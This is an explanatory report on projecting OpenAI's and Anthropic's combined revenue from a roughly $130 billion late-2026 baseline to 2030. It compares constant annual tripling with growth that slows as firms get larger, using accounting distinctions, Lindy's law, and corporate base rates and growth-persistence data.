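# Projecting AI lab revenue to 2030 with constant or slowing growth

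## What is being projected, and from what starting point

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest AI labs, companies whose main business is building and selling frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day). Forecasters of AI progress often project the two labs' revenue several years ahead to estimate how much compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) the labs will be able to buy. In late 2026, their combined revenue was running at about $130 billion a year. Projections for 2030 depend mostly on whether they assume that growth stays constant, here at a tripling every year, or slows as the companies get larger, as it has at most fast-growing firms.

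### Why forecasters project revenue

AI labs pay for chips and data centres with money from customers and investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts pay for more compute, and more compute makes better AI. If the loop holds, a revenue curve is a rough guide to how fast AI can improve.

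In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.956 billion and spent 58% of it, $9.863 billion, on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The figures come from accounts that became public when Anthropic filed to list its shares.

OpenAI depends more on investors. It expected about $35 billion of actual revenue for 2026, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also expected to burn $45 billion of cash that year, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which cites The Information. On those figures, investors' money would cover more than half of OpenAI's spending.

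Investors look at revenue when deciding whether to keep funding a lab. OpenAI's sales were flat through October and November 2026, and the company was struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both its valuation and the amount it sought. Forlini gives the slowdown as one possible reason. Anthropic was still growing fast when it went public in November, and in early December its shares traded 45% above the offer price. Two companies in one season are weak evidence, but they fit the view that revenue helps attract outside capital.

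The labs have also ordered compute because they expect growth. Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, more than double the $33.2 billion the company booked in the first nine months of the year.

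### Run rate and recognised revenue

News reports about the labs use "revenue" for two different numbers. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past quarter or year under standard accounting rules (GAAP in the United States). Run rate is revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a full year. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected Anthropic's announcements, the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12.

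Suppose a company sells $100 million in January and its sales grow 9.6% a month, a pace that triples them in a year. In December it sells $274 million, so its run rate is 12 × $274 million, or about $3.3 billion. Its recognised revenue for the year, the sum of all twelve months, is $2.1 billion. The run rate is higher because it is based on December alone, while recognised revenue includes the earlier months, when sales were lower.

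The faster a company grows, the wider the gap between its run rate and its recognised revenue. Anthropic recognised about $4.6 billion for 2025, while its run rate at the end of that year was around $9 billion. It is therefore easy to overstate growth by accidentally comparing a run rate with recognised revenue. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026 was nine times its run rate at the end of 2025, but nearly eighteen times its recognised revenue for 2025.

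No accounting rule sets how companies calculate a run rate. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own. Anthropic has published its formula, which multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees times 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, citing the company's share-listing documents). Willison (2026) had quoted the same formula in May from a Reuters Breakingviews column with an anonymous source, so Anthropic seems to have kept the same method as the numbers grew.

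Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If October had the same split, the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported corresponds to about $4.9 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.4 billion of monthly subscriptions. One busy month therefore changes the total a lot. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast, that no outside party has verified it, and that holidays can affect it significantly. It can also include revenue from customers the company later finds broke its usage policies. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue over those nine months.

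Some people doubted Anthropic's run rates altogether. The writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical when the company announced $30 billion in April 2026. Willison argued in reply to such doubts that Anthropic published these numbers while raising money, that lying to investors would be securities fraud, and that a share listing would soon reveal the true figures. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its accounts support his argument. It recognised $11.555 billion in revenue for April to June, an annual pace of $46 billion. That is about the average to expect if its run rate was $30 billion at the start of the quarter and passed $47 billion in May.

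### Gross and net accounting

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The gap comes from different ways of counting the same sales, not from a loss of customers.

Both labs sell some of their AI through cloud platforms, which rent out computing. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $30 (an invented share), Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the $30 as an expense. This is called gross accounting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI uses net accounting and books only the $70 it receives. Both methods comply with GAAP, and each company chooses based on its view of who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering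 the product. The $70 billion was OpenAI's revenue "grossed up" to Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two.

According to 董's summary of the Bloomberg report, investors tried to convert all the figures to one method but concluded that they did not have enough information to do it accurately. So any sum of the two labs' headline figures adds a net number to a gross one.

If cloud platforms handle a steady share of a lab's sales on steady terms, gross and net revenue grow by the same percentage, so the choice between them changes a projection's level but not its growth rate. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable in principle as long as a company uses it consistently. The choice matters more for estimating how much compute a lab can buy, because gross revenue includes the cloud provider's cut, which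 the lab can't spend.

### Tripling in other units

The growth factor is revenue at the end of a year divided by revenue at its start. Tripling is a growth factor of 3, or growth of 200% (not 300%, because only the added revenue counts as growth). The quarterly growth factor is the fourth root of 3, or 1.316, so revenue grows by about 32% a quarter. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or 7.6 months. The same formulas work for other annual growth factors, with the new factor in place of 3.

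| Growth factor per year | Growth per year | Growth per quarter | Growth per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200% | 32% | 9.6% | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 100% | 19% | 5.9% | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 50% | 11% | 3.4% | 20.5 months |
| 1.25 | 25% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 37 months |

From top to bottom, the rows also show the kind of slowdown that You and Bye outline for a maturing industry, in which revenue first triples each year, then doubles, then grows 50%, and then grows 20–30%, like that of today's tech giants.

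Quarterly growth rates mislead people because they sound lower than the annual growth they imply. Anthropic's recognised revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. Headlines could fairly call that a slowdown, but four quarters in a row at 47% would still multiply revenue by more than 4.6, well above a tripling.

### The $130 billion baseline

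The projection starts from a combined run rate of about $130 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, based on the most recent figures. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, the latest figure the company has published. The sum is $131 billion, which is rounded to $130 billion because neither figure is exact to the nearest billion.

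Anthropic's number is better supported than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported its number in a filing with the US securities regulator, and it is consistent with the company's recognised revenue. Third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion annualises to about $68 billion, a little below the $71 billion run rate that Ehsan calculates for the end of that quarter. OpenAI's number comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as Forlini notes, and OpenAI has published no accounts to check it against.

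OpenAI's quarterly revenue still allows a rough check of the $50 billion figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the recognised revenue that OpenAI reported to investors, according to a person familiar with the matter. Mills had the grossed-up run rate growing by more than 70% over the same quarter. If the net run rate grew at that pace too, it rose from about $29 billion to $50 billion, and a steady climb between those points produces almost exactly $10 billion in three months. A climb to $70 billion at the same pace would have produced nearly $14 billion. So $50 billion looks right as a net figure, although this check also relies on leaks.

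The $130 billion baseline is probably too low for the end of 2026. Anthropic added about $10 billion of run rate in October alone, and two more months like that would bring the combined total to around $150 billion by the end of the year. That pace may not continue, since Anthropic itself warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Counting OpenAI's sales gross would add another $20 billion. Both adjustments together would raise the baseline to about $170 billion, a difference equal to three months of growth if the companies' combined revenue triples every year.

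An error in the annual growth factor affects the 2030 projection far more than a similar error in the baseline. A baseline that is 10% too high makes the projection 10% too high. If the growth factor is set at 3 when the true value is 2.7, also about 10% off, the error compounds over four years, and true 2030 revenue is about a third lower than projected.

The baseline covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it leaves out other AI sellers such as Google, whose main business is not selling AI. Exponential View, a research firm cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026. According to You and Bye, every other dedicated model developer had revenue below $1 billion a year as of late 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore account for most of the market for frontier models, but other companies' revenue could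 also pay for compute.

Both curves start from revenue of $130 billion a year. The constant-growth curve triples revenue every year, reaching about $10.5 trillion a year at the end of 2030 after four triplings. In the slowing-growth curve, each year's percentage growth is only a fraction of the previous year's, and that fraction is called growth persistence. If revenue triples in 2027 and percentage growth then halves each year (a persistence of 0.5), revenue reaches about $1.5 trillion a year at the end of 2030, about a seventh of the constant-growth figure.

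## The case for holding growth at a tripling a year

### Where the tripling came from

The assumption that AI revenue triples every year comes from OpenAI's revenue, which was $1 billion in 2023 and around $4 billion in 2024. Dean (2025) used those figures in *Compute Forecast* to project the revenue of OpenBrain, a fictional leading lab, through 2027. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

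Dean summarized the result as growth of around 3x a year, but also expected growth to slow gradually. Growth does slow in the year-by-year figures, where growth persistence is always below 1.

| Year | Revenue | Growth factor | Growth persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (OpenAI) | $1 billion | – | – |
| 2024 (OpenAI) | $4 billion | 4 | – |
| 2025 (projected) | $14 billion | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| 2026 (projected) | $45 billion | 3.2 | 0.89 |
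| 2027 (projected) | $140 billion | 3.1 | 0.95 |

Growth therefore slows in this projection, although the slowing has almost stopped by 2027. Dean thought AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would keep growth high by attracting customers willing to pay a lot for something like a remote worker. As Dean acknowledges, the projection assumes the scenario's rapid AI progress, so it is not a guide to revenue if AI improves more slowly.

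Dean also cites a projection by the forecasting company FutureSearch, in which OpenBrain reaches $100 billion of revenue in mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at the companies that had grown fastest from $1 billion to $100 billion and found that this growth had been taking less time. Growing that much in four years would set a record, but it would fit the trend. FutureSearch then estimated which AI agents customers might buy, from customer service representatives to researchers, and at what prices.

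Five months after Dean's forecast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report for Google DeepMind, described tripling as the industry's current trend. Its summary gives lab revenue growth as 3x a year, but its chapter on investment gives 2–3x. Over five years, doubling annually multiplies revenue by 32, while tripling multiplies it by 243.

Epoch AI treats trend extrapolation as the default in forecasting. The forecaster measures how something has grown, looks into the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Past trends imply an amount of compute for 2030 that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI asked whether anyone would pay for it. If revenue also stayed on trend, it would reach a similar size, and developers would see evidence at each step that the spending was paying off.

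### Who uses it as a forecast

Dean's forecast stops at 2027, and growth slows slightly before then. Epoch's 2030 figure shows what revenue would be if the trend held. Neither predicted that revenue would triple every year until 2030.

Epoch AI has since used constant growth mainly as a trend line to compare results against. In February 2026, it fitted constant growth of 3.4x a year to OpenAI's revenue and 10x a year to Anthropic's to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, but warned that these were not all-things-considered forecasts. In its newsletter, it called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues".

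The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates frontier-lab revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is close to the size of the world economy. The group admits that there is something silly about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but it still gives the result some weight. Its main forecast extrapolates AI capabilities instead, partly because revenue trends change so often.

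### The premises

The case for a constant growth factor of 3 is that revenue has at least tripled every year so far, nobody can say when that will stop, and the potential market is big enough for several more triplings.

The first premise fits the years on record well. You and Bye add the two labs together so that customers who switch from OpenAI to Anthropic don't count as growth. The combined run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. A rise from there to $130 billion is another factor of 4.3. A growth factor of 3 is lower than the growth in any of these three years, so it already allows for some slowdown from the recent pace.

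Three years of data from two companies is limited evidence, though, and the labs were tiny when the record began. At the start of 2024 they earned less in a year than they now earn in a week. Some of their growth has also come from taking a larger share of the world's compute, as Epoch AI points out, and they can't keep doing that indefinitely.

On the second premise, nearly everyone agrees that growth must level off eventually, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell when. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, and forecasters of solar power kept expecting yearly additions to stop growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI capabilities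 and projected a levelling-off, but the next AI model released exceeded their projection.

Alexander suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend should use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In Alexander's version, a trend that is T years old has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the formula gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

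Alexander was writing about AI capabilities, but the formula works the same way for revenue. The labs' combined revenue has at least tripled each year since the start of 2024, so the trend is about three years old. The formula gives it a 3/7, or 43%, chance of lasting four more years, to the end of 2030. Counting from the start of 2023, ChatGPT's first full year on sale, raises the chance to 50%. Not knowing when the trend will end therefore justifies roughly even odds on the constant-growth curve, but it doesn't justify treating that curve as the expected outcome.

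As Alexander says, it is better to understand the process behind the trend. Someone forecasting an epidemic can count the people who haven't caught the disease yet. The equivalent for AI revenue is the spending that could still go to AI, which is what the third premise is about.

Most products grow more slowly once they have filled one market. The AI Futures Project argues that AI could be an exception, because in principle it can do everything. If so, its market includes most of the work employers pay people to do. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. The constant-growth curve reaches about a fifth of that at the end of 2030.

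That comparison makes tripling look easier to sustain than it is. AI that replaces a worker will usually sell for less than the worker's wage, especially if several labs compete to sell it. If the labs charged a fifth of the wage (an invented figure), then to earn $10.5 trillion they would have to do all the work that people now do for pay, unless lower prices led customers to buy far more of it. Total wages set a very high ceiling, but the labs' revenue could flatten well below it.

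### One S-curve after another

A company grows at a constant percentage when the revenue it adds each year is proportional to its size. One reason to expect this of AI labs is that they can spend revenue on compute to build better AI, which can then bring in more revenue. But better models bring in more revenue only if customers have new uses for them. Supporters of constant growth therefore expect a series of S-curves, in which each new capability opens a market before the previous market fills up.

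An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of successive S-curves. Propeller planes improved until they neared their limits, then turbojets took over and the record kept climbing. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when ramjets reached their limit and nobody was willing to pay for a successor. Anyone looking only at propellers would have predicted the end of progress too soon.

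You and Bye count two such waves in AI revenue so far. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's language models were a niche product, and the company made only $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about 3x in 2024. The second wave came from coding agents, which You and Bye think crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter.

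For revenue to keep tripling, the waves also have to keep getting bigger, because each year's new revenue must be twice the labs' total revenue the year before. From a baseline of $130 billion, that means adding $260 billion in 2027 and about $7 trillion in 2030. Another product as successful as coding agents would supply part of the 2027 increase but very little of the 2030 one. The later waves would have to come from something much broader, such as AI that can do most office work.

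### Progress and adoption

You and Bye separate two sources of revenue growth: technical progress, which gives customers something new to buy, and diffusion, the spread of existing AI to more people and uses. Diffusion usually slows a lot after a few years because the remaining customers become harder to find. Technical progress can keep adding revenue for as long as it continues.

Past revenue figures combine the effects of better AI and wider adoption. The case for constant growth is strongest if each improvement in AI starts its own wave of adoption. If there is instead one long wave of adopting AI in general, better models will speed it up for a while but won't prevent it from ending.

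In the interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described two fast exponentials, one in AI capabilities and a later one in adoption. His example was Claude Code, a coding agent that a single developer can start using immediately. A large company has to get legal approval and set up access for its staff, so it adopts the product many months later than a startup, even when its developers would benefit just as much. On this view, much of the revenue from today's models hasn't arrived yet. You and Bye agree that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a time even if AI progress stopped now.

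Patel was sceptical that slow adoption explains much. AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and the company can copy an AI it already trusts. Companies hire new employees all the time, so if they hold back from buying AI, it is more likely because AI can't yet do the job. In that case, there is less unmet demand for today's models, and revenue depends more directly on the next ones.

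In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project modelled the leading lab's revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress that combines many tests. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The group expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow soon, so it assumed a current rate of 5–7x a year.

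At 5–7x per 15 points, revenue triples with every 8 to 10 points, so AI progress could slow by about a third and revenue would still triple each year. This is probably the best quantitative support for the constant-growth curve, because it explains the growth by something other than past growth. But the group notes that the model leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that labs use to serve customers, and that revenue may stop rising exponentially with the index.

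### Were coding agents the last spurt?

You and Bye raise the possibility that coding agents caused one last burst of growth, after which AI will mature like other industries. Programmers are unusually good customers for AI because they adopt new tools quickly and can often check the output by running it. The next group of customers may be slower to adopt it and harder to please.

Supporters of constant growth have a decent answer in the record since ChatGPT. ChatGPT's launch was also a one-off burst, and growth slowed afterwards, but the two labs' combined revenue still tripled in 2024, a quiet year between the ChatGPT and coding-agent waves. This suggests that revenue can keep tripling without a breakthrough on the scale of coding agents every year. But revenue started 2024 at only about $2 billion, and adding $4 billion between major products is much easier than adding $260 billion.

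Whether growth holds steady or slows depends on how many more thresholds lie ahead. You and Bye suggest two: AI that can take on large projects and AI that can automate office work outside programming. Revenue figures can show that AI has crossed a threshold soon after it happens, but not in advance, which is why You and Bye treat each further quarter of very fast growth as important evidence. OpenAI's flat sales in October and November 2026 are evidence for slowing growth.

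### Larsen's argument from tenfold growth

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project made a more extreme argument from constant growth in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and nearly $10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

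Larsen then guessed that the leading lab would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here AGI meant AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. Larsen chose the lower limit because AGI seemed unlikely before the end of 2026. At the upper limit, the company would be taking in about a tenth of current world output, and the whole AI industry perhaps half or more, which would be hard to imagine without AGI. Together, the two steps put AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

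Larsen doubted the first step and thought growth would probably slow, but didn't know when. Amodei likewise told Patel he guessed that Anthropic's tenfold growth would slow somewhat during 2026 but remain fast. The dates depend heavily on the growth factor. If Anthropic's revenue triples each year from its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, it passes $10 trillion in early 2031. Tripling also avoids the objection to Larsen's version that revenue can't grow tenfold while compute only triples unless revenue per chip rises greatly.

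One critic called the argument circular. If Anthropic needs AGI to earn $10 trillion, then anyone who predicts $10 trillion has already assumed AGI and can't use the prediction as evidence for it. The critic compared this to arguing that a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks must be a mutant, because if it keeps doubling it will outgrow every dog that has ever lived, and only a mutant could do that.

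A defender replied that people know puppies stop growing because they have seen many grow up, but they have no comparable experience with AI. The defender argued that AI could plausibly take over most of the economy, since people do all of that work now and AI could in principle learn to do it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should explain why revenue growth will slow. The critic agreed that AI differs from puppies but maintained the narrower objection that the argument counts the same evidence twice. The critic was happy with another participant's suggestion to drop the term AGI and say only that, at current growth, Anthropic's AI would take over huge parts of the economy within a few years.

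Another objection was that AI only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion without AGI after another decade of adoption. One of the argument's supporters conceded this and limited the claim to the next two years or so. Companies couldn't rebuild industries around ordinary AI that quickly, so revenue on that scale by 2029 would have to come from something close to a replacement for human professionals.

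The critic's narrower complaint also applies to the constant-growth curve. Earning $10.5 trillion a year by the end of 2030 would almost certainly require AI that can do a large share of the world's paid work. Someone who sees a 20% chance of such AI by then should think the curve has at most a 20% chance of being right, however smooth the revenue trend has been.

The complaint is weaker for the first year or two. You and Bye argue that if AI keeps improving briskly until August 2027 and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. The constant-growth curve reaches $390 billion at the end of 2027. A forecaster can accept that first tripling without expecting AI to transform the economy, but accepting all four triplings requires that expectation.

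### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye also calculate what happens if revenue keeps tripling. Tripling every year is close to growing tenfold every two years, so $100 billion a year becomes $1 trillion after two years, $10 trillion after four and $100 trillion after six, which is about the size of the world economy today. In less than four years, the labs' annual revenue would match a year's growth in the world economy. You and Bye call the six-year figure "not really a reasonable forecast", and use it to make the current growth rate easier to grasp.

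Revenue that triples every year from $130 billion at the end of 2026 would match today's world economy, about $110 trillion, in early 2033. The comparison is loose, because GDP counts only the value that each business adds to what it buys, and a company's revenue can be larger than that. AI could also make the economy grow faster. But even if the world economy were twice as large, revenue would match it only 7.6 months later, the time it takes to double. Tripling can't last much beyond six years without an economic transformation far larger than any in history.

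The tripling could still last until 2030. At the end of that year, the constant-growth curve reaches a little under a tenth of today's world economy, which is extraordinary for two companies but not impossible. Almost any growth rate gives an absurd result if extended far enough. A company with $1 billion in sales that grows 20% a year would outgrow today's world economy in 64 years, but that is no reason to doubt its sales forecast for next year.

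The labs' case is different because tripling would lead to an absurd result in only about six years. A projection to 2030 covers four of those years, so the slowdown would have to come in the last two. If tripling is equally likely to end at any point in the six years, the chance that it lasts through 2030 is about one in three. That is lower than the 43% from Lindy's law, which doesn't account for a ceiling.

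## The case for growth that slows as firms get larger

Hardly any company with more than $50 billion in sales has grown even 45% in a year, let alone tripled. People who expect the labs' growth to slow think that whatever held those companies back will also hold back OpenAI and Anthropic. They can think this and still expect AI to keep improving and the labs to become much larger. Even with a growth persistence of 0.5, the labs' combined revenue rises about elevenfold by the end of 2030.

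### Why percentage growth falls

Growth slows as a market runs out of new customers. *Bayes and Base Rates*, a paper by two Morgan Stanley investment researchers (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), cites an estimate that 16% of people had used generative AI by the second half of 2025, and presents this as a sign of how much room is left. That share could triple to 48%, but it could not triple again. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook needed four and a half years, and a product that spreads so quickly also runs out of new users quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's user growth was slowing and it had missed revenue goals as a result, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026). Anthropic is less exposed to this slowdown because most of its revenue comes from usage fees, which can rise without any new customers.

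Each further tripling also requires three times as much new revenue as the one before. The labs' combined run rate rose by about $100 billion in 2026. Even if they added another $100 billion every year, their growth would fall to 77% in 2027, 43% in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 23% in 2030. Customers can at first pay for AI from their budgets for trying new software, but later the money has to come from something much bigger, such as wages. On the constant-growth curve, combined revenue passes $3.5 trillion a year at the end of 2029. If the labs split that evenly, each would take in about two and a half times as much as Walmart or Amazon, the largest companies by sales, at around $700 billion a year each.

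Competition pushes prices down. If prices halve, the labs must sell six times as much AI to triple their revenue. Cheaper AI attracts new uses, so revenue can still rise. Mauboussin and Callahan note that the labs compete with Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which have enough money to sell AI cheaply for years. A price war would lower the labs' combined revenue, whereas ordinary rivalry only moves customers from one lab to the other.

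Products also mature, and McKinsey's *SaaS and the Rule of 40* describes growth slowing as a business nears the top of its first S-curve. In May 2021, McKinsey looked at 100 public American software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent software to customers by subscription. All had revenue above $100 million, and their median growth was 22%.

A company can delay this slowdown by launching new products, and OpenAI plans to. It expects about half of its 2028 revenue to come from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, and the rest will probably depend on newer businesses such as advertising, shopping and the automation of office work. But growth in new products slows too. Mills reports that OpenAI told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. Annual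 advertising growth would therefore fall from 340% in 2027 to 89% in 2030. The $8.5 billion increase in 2027 would also be only about 3% of the $260 billion that the two labs need to add that year to triple their revenue.

### How fast companies this large have grown

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for American companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years. According to The Decoder, he found seven in half a century. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI was then forecasting that it would achieve the same growth in about three years.

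Seven companies make a very small reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) uses a much larger one, made up of the world's thousand largest companies by stock-market value from 1950 to 2015, including those that later disappeared. It sorts them by sales and calculates how fast each company grew, after inflation, over the following one, three, five and ten years. The table shows some of the size groups, in 2015 dollars.

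| Sales at the start | Average yearly growth over three years | Grew over 45% in one year | Averaged over 45% for three years | Averaged over 45% for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 21.2% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| $2–3 billion | 7.2% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| $12–25 billion | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Over $25 billion | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

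The $50 billion threshold is roughly $70 billion in today's money, so Anthropic is above it and OpenAI is in the group above $25 billion. In the largest group, revenue grew by more than 45% in a single year in 32 of 2,484 cases. It did not grow that fast over three years in any of 2,152 cases.

Taken literally, these base rates (how often something happened in the reference class) make both curves look unlikely. Growth of 45% a year would turn $130 billion into about $575 billion by the end of 2030. The slowing-growth curve with a persistence of 0.5 averages 83% a year, which is much slower than tripling but would also break every record in the reference class.

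Mauboussin and colleagues use Tesla to illustrate the base rates. In February 2015, Elon Musk hoped to increase Tesla's sales by 50% a year for ten years, starting from about $6 billion. No company of that size had grown faster than 30–35% a year for that long, and only 0.2% had grown that fast. Tesla's sales grew roughly sixteenfold over the decade, or about 32% a year before adjusting for inflation. That growth was exceptional but far below Musk's goal, as the base rates had suggested it would be.

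Mauboussin and Callahan later applied the method to OpenAI. In autumn 2025, the company forecast $145 billion of revenue in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, which means growth of 108% a year for five years. The researchers looked at 18,897 five-year periods in which an American public company started with $2–5 billion in sales. No company grew that fast in any of them, and average growth was 7% a year. OpenAI also forecast $200 billion for 2030, which required growth of 73% a year from its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. No company in their data that started with at least $6.5 billion had grown that fast over five years.

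To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, Mauboussin and Callahan use rules of thumb, such as dividing 3 by the number of observations, and get less than 0.1%. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the 18,897 periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Mauboussin and Callahan would raise the odds because people took up ChatGPT so fast and OpenAI's revenue grew about 250% in 2025, but they still consider the forecast unlikely to come true.

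### How much growth carries over to the next year

Base rates by size show how rare fast growth is, but projecting a slowdown also requires an estimate of how quickly growth slows. The standard academic study of this is *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003). Its main finding is that fast earnings growth doesn't persist beyond chance, but it did find persistence in sales growth, which is the relevant measure for the labs' revenue.

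Chan and colleagues counted how many American companies between 1951 and 1998 grew faster than the median company for several years in a row. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would do so for five years. In earnings, 3.0% did. In sales, 6.3% of all companies and 8.5% of technology companies did. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep its sales rising by entering new markets, launching products or discounting heavily, often at the expense of profits. According to Stockopedia, the investment firm Verdad later repeated the study and also found that growth was more persistent in revenue than in earnings.

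The median company's sales grew about 11% a year in this study, so a company that had just tripled its sales could see its growth fall from 200% to 20% and still count as persistent for beating the median. The study is better evidence on how growth varies with company size. Over five years, the top 2% of all companies grew at least 40% a year, while the top 2% of large companies grew at least 28% a year.

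Mauboussin and colleagues measured the carry-over more directly. They found a correlation of 0.30 between a company's sales growth in one year and the next, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. A simple forecast assumes that a company's growth rate keeps 30% of its distance from the average. Companies with over $50 billion in sales grew 2.3% in an average year, so one whose sales had just tripled (200% growth) would be forecast to grow 2.3 + 0.30 × (200 − 2.3), or about 62%, the year after, a persistence of 0.31. However, the researchers capped extreme growth rates before calculating the correlation, so the formula may not hold for a company growing 200%.

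Investors in SaaS companies routinely track growth persistence, and their figures are mostly higher. Scale Venture Partners has a rule that next year's growth tends to be 85% of this year's. The rule applies to companies with up to $1 billion in revenue that are growing 10–120% a year, so it doesn't cover companies as large or as fast-growing as the labs.

*Persistence and predictability of SaaS growth*, by Point Nine, another investment firm, tested the idea on 218 pairs of consecutive years from 75 public SaaS companies. The median persistence was 0.89, but the spread was wide, and growth rose in more than a third of the pairs. In Point Nine's own portfolio of younger companies, the median was 0.75. In the best straight-line fit to the public companies, next year's growth is 0.43 times this year's plus 21 percentage points. By that formula, a company growing 200% would grow 107% the next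 year, then 67%, then 50%. Point Nine is a little suspicious of the 21 points because they imply that slow-growing companies speed up.

The newest and least encouraging figures come from ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)*, which covers more than 700 private software companies that grew at least 20% in 2024. The median company grew 43% as fast in 2025 as in 2024, and only 18% grew at least as fast. Of the companies that had at least tripled in 2024, 13% tripled again and 36% at least doubled, while a third grew less than 25%. Median growth in this group was between 50% and 74%.

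| Evidence | Growth in the year after a tripling | Implied persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Mauboussin and colleagues, correlation among large companies | 62% | 0.31 |
| ChartMogul, median of companies that had at least tripled | 50–74% | 0.37 at most |
| Point Nine, line through public SaaS companies | 107% | 0.53 |
| Scale Venture Partners, rule of thumb | 170% | 0.85 |

Only ChartMogul's figure comes directly from companies that had just tripled their revenue. But many of those companies were tiny (the minimum was $10,000 of revenue a month), and 2025 was a worse year than 2024 for the whole group.

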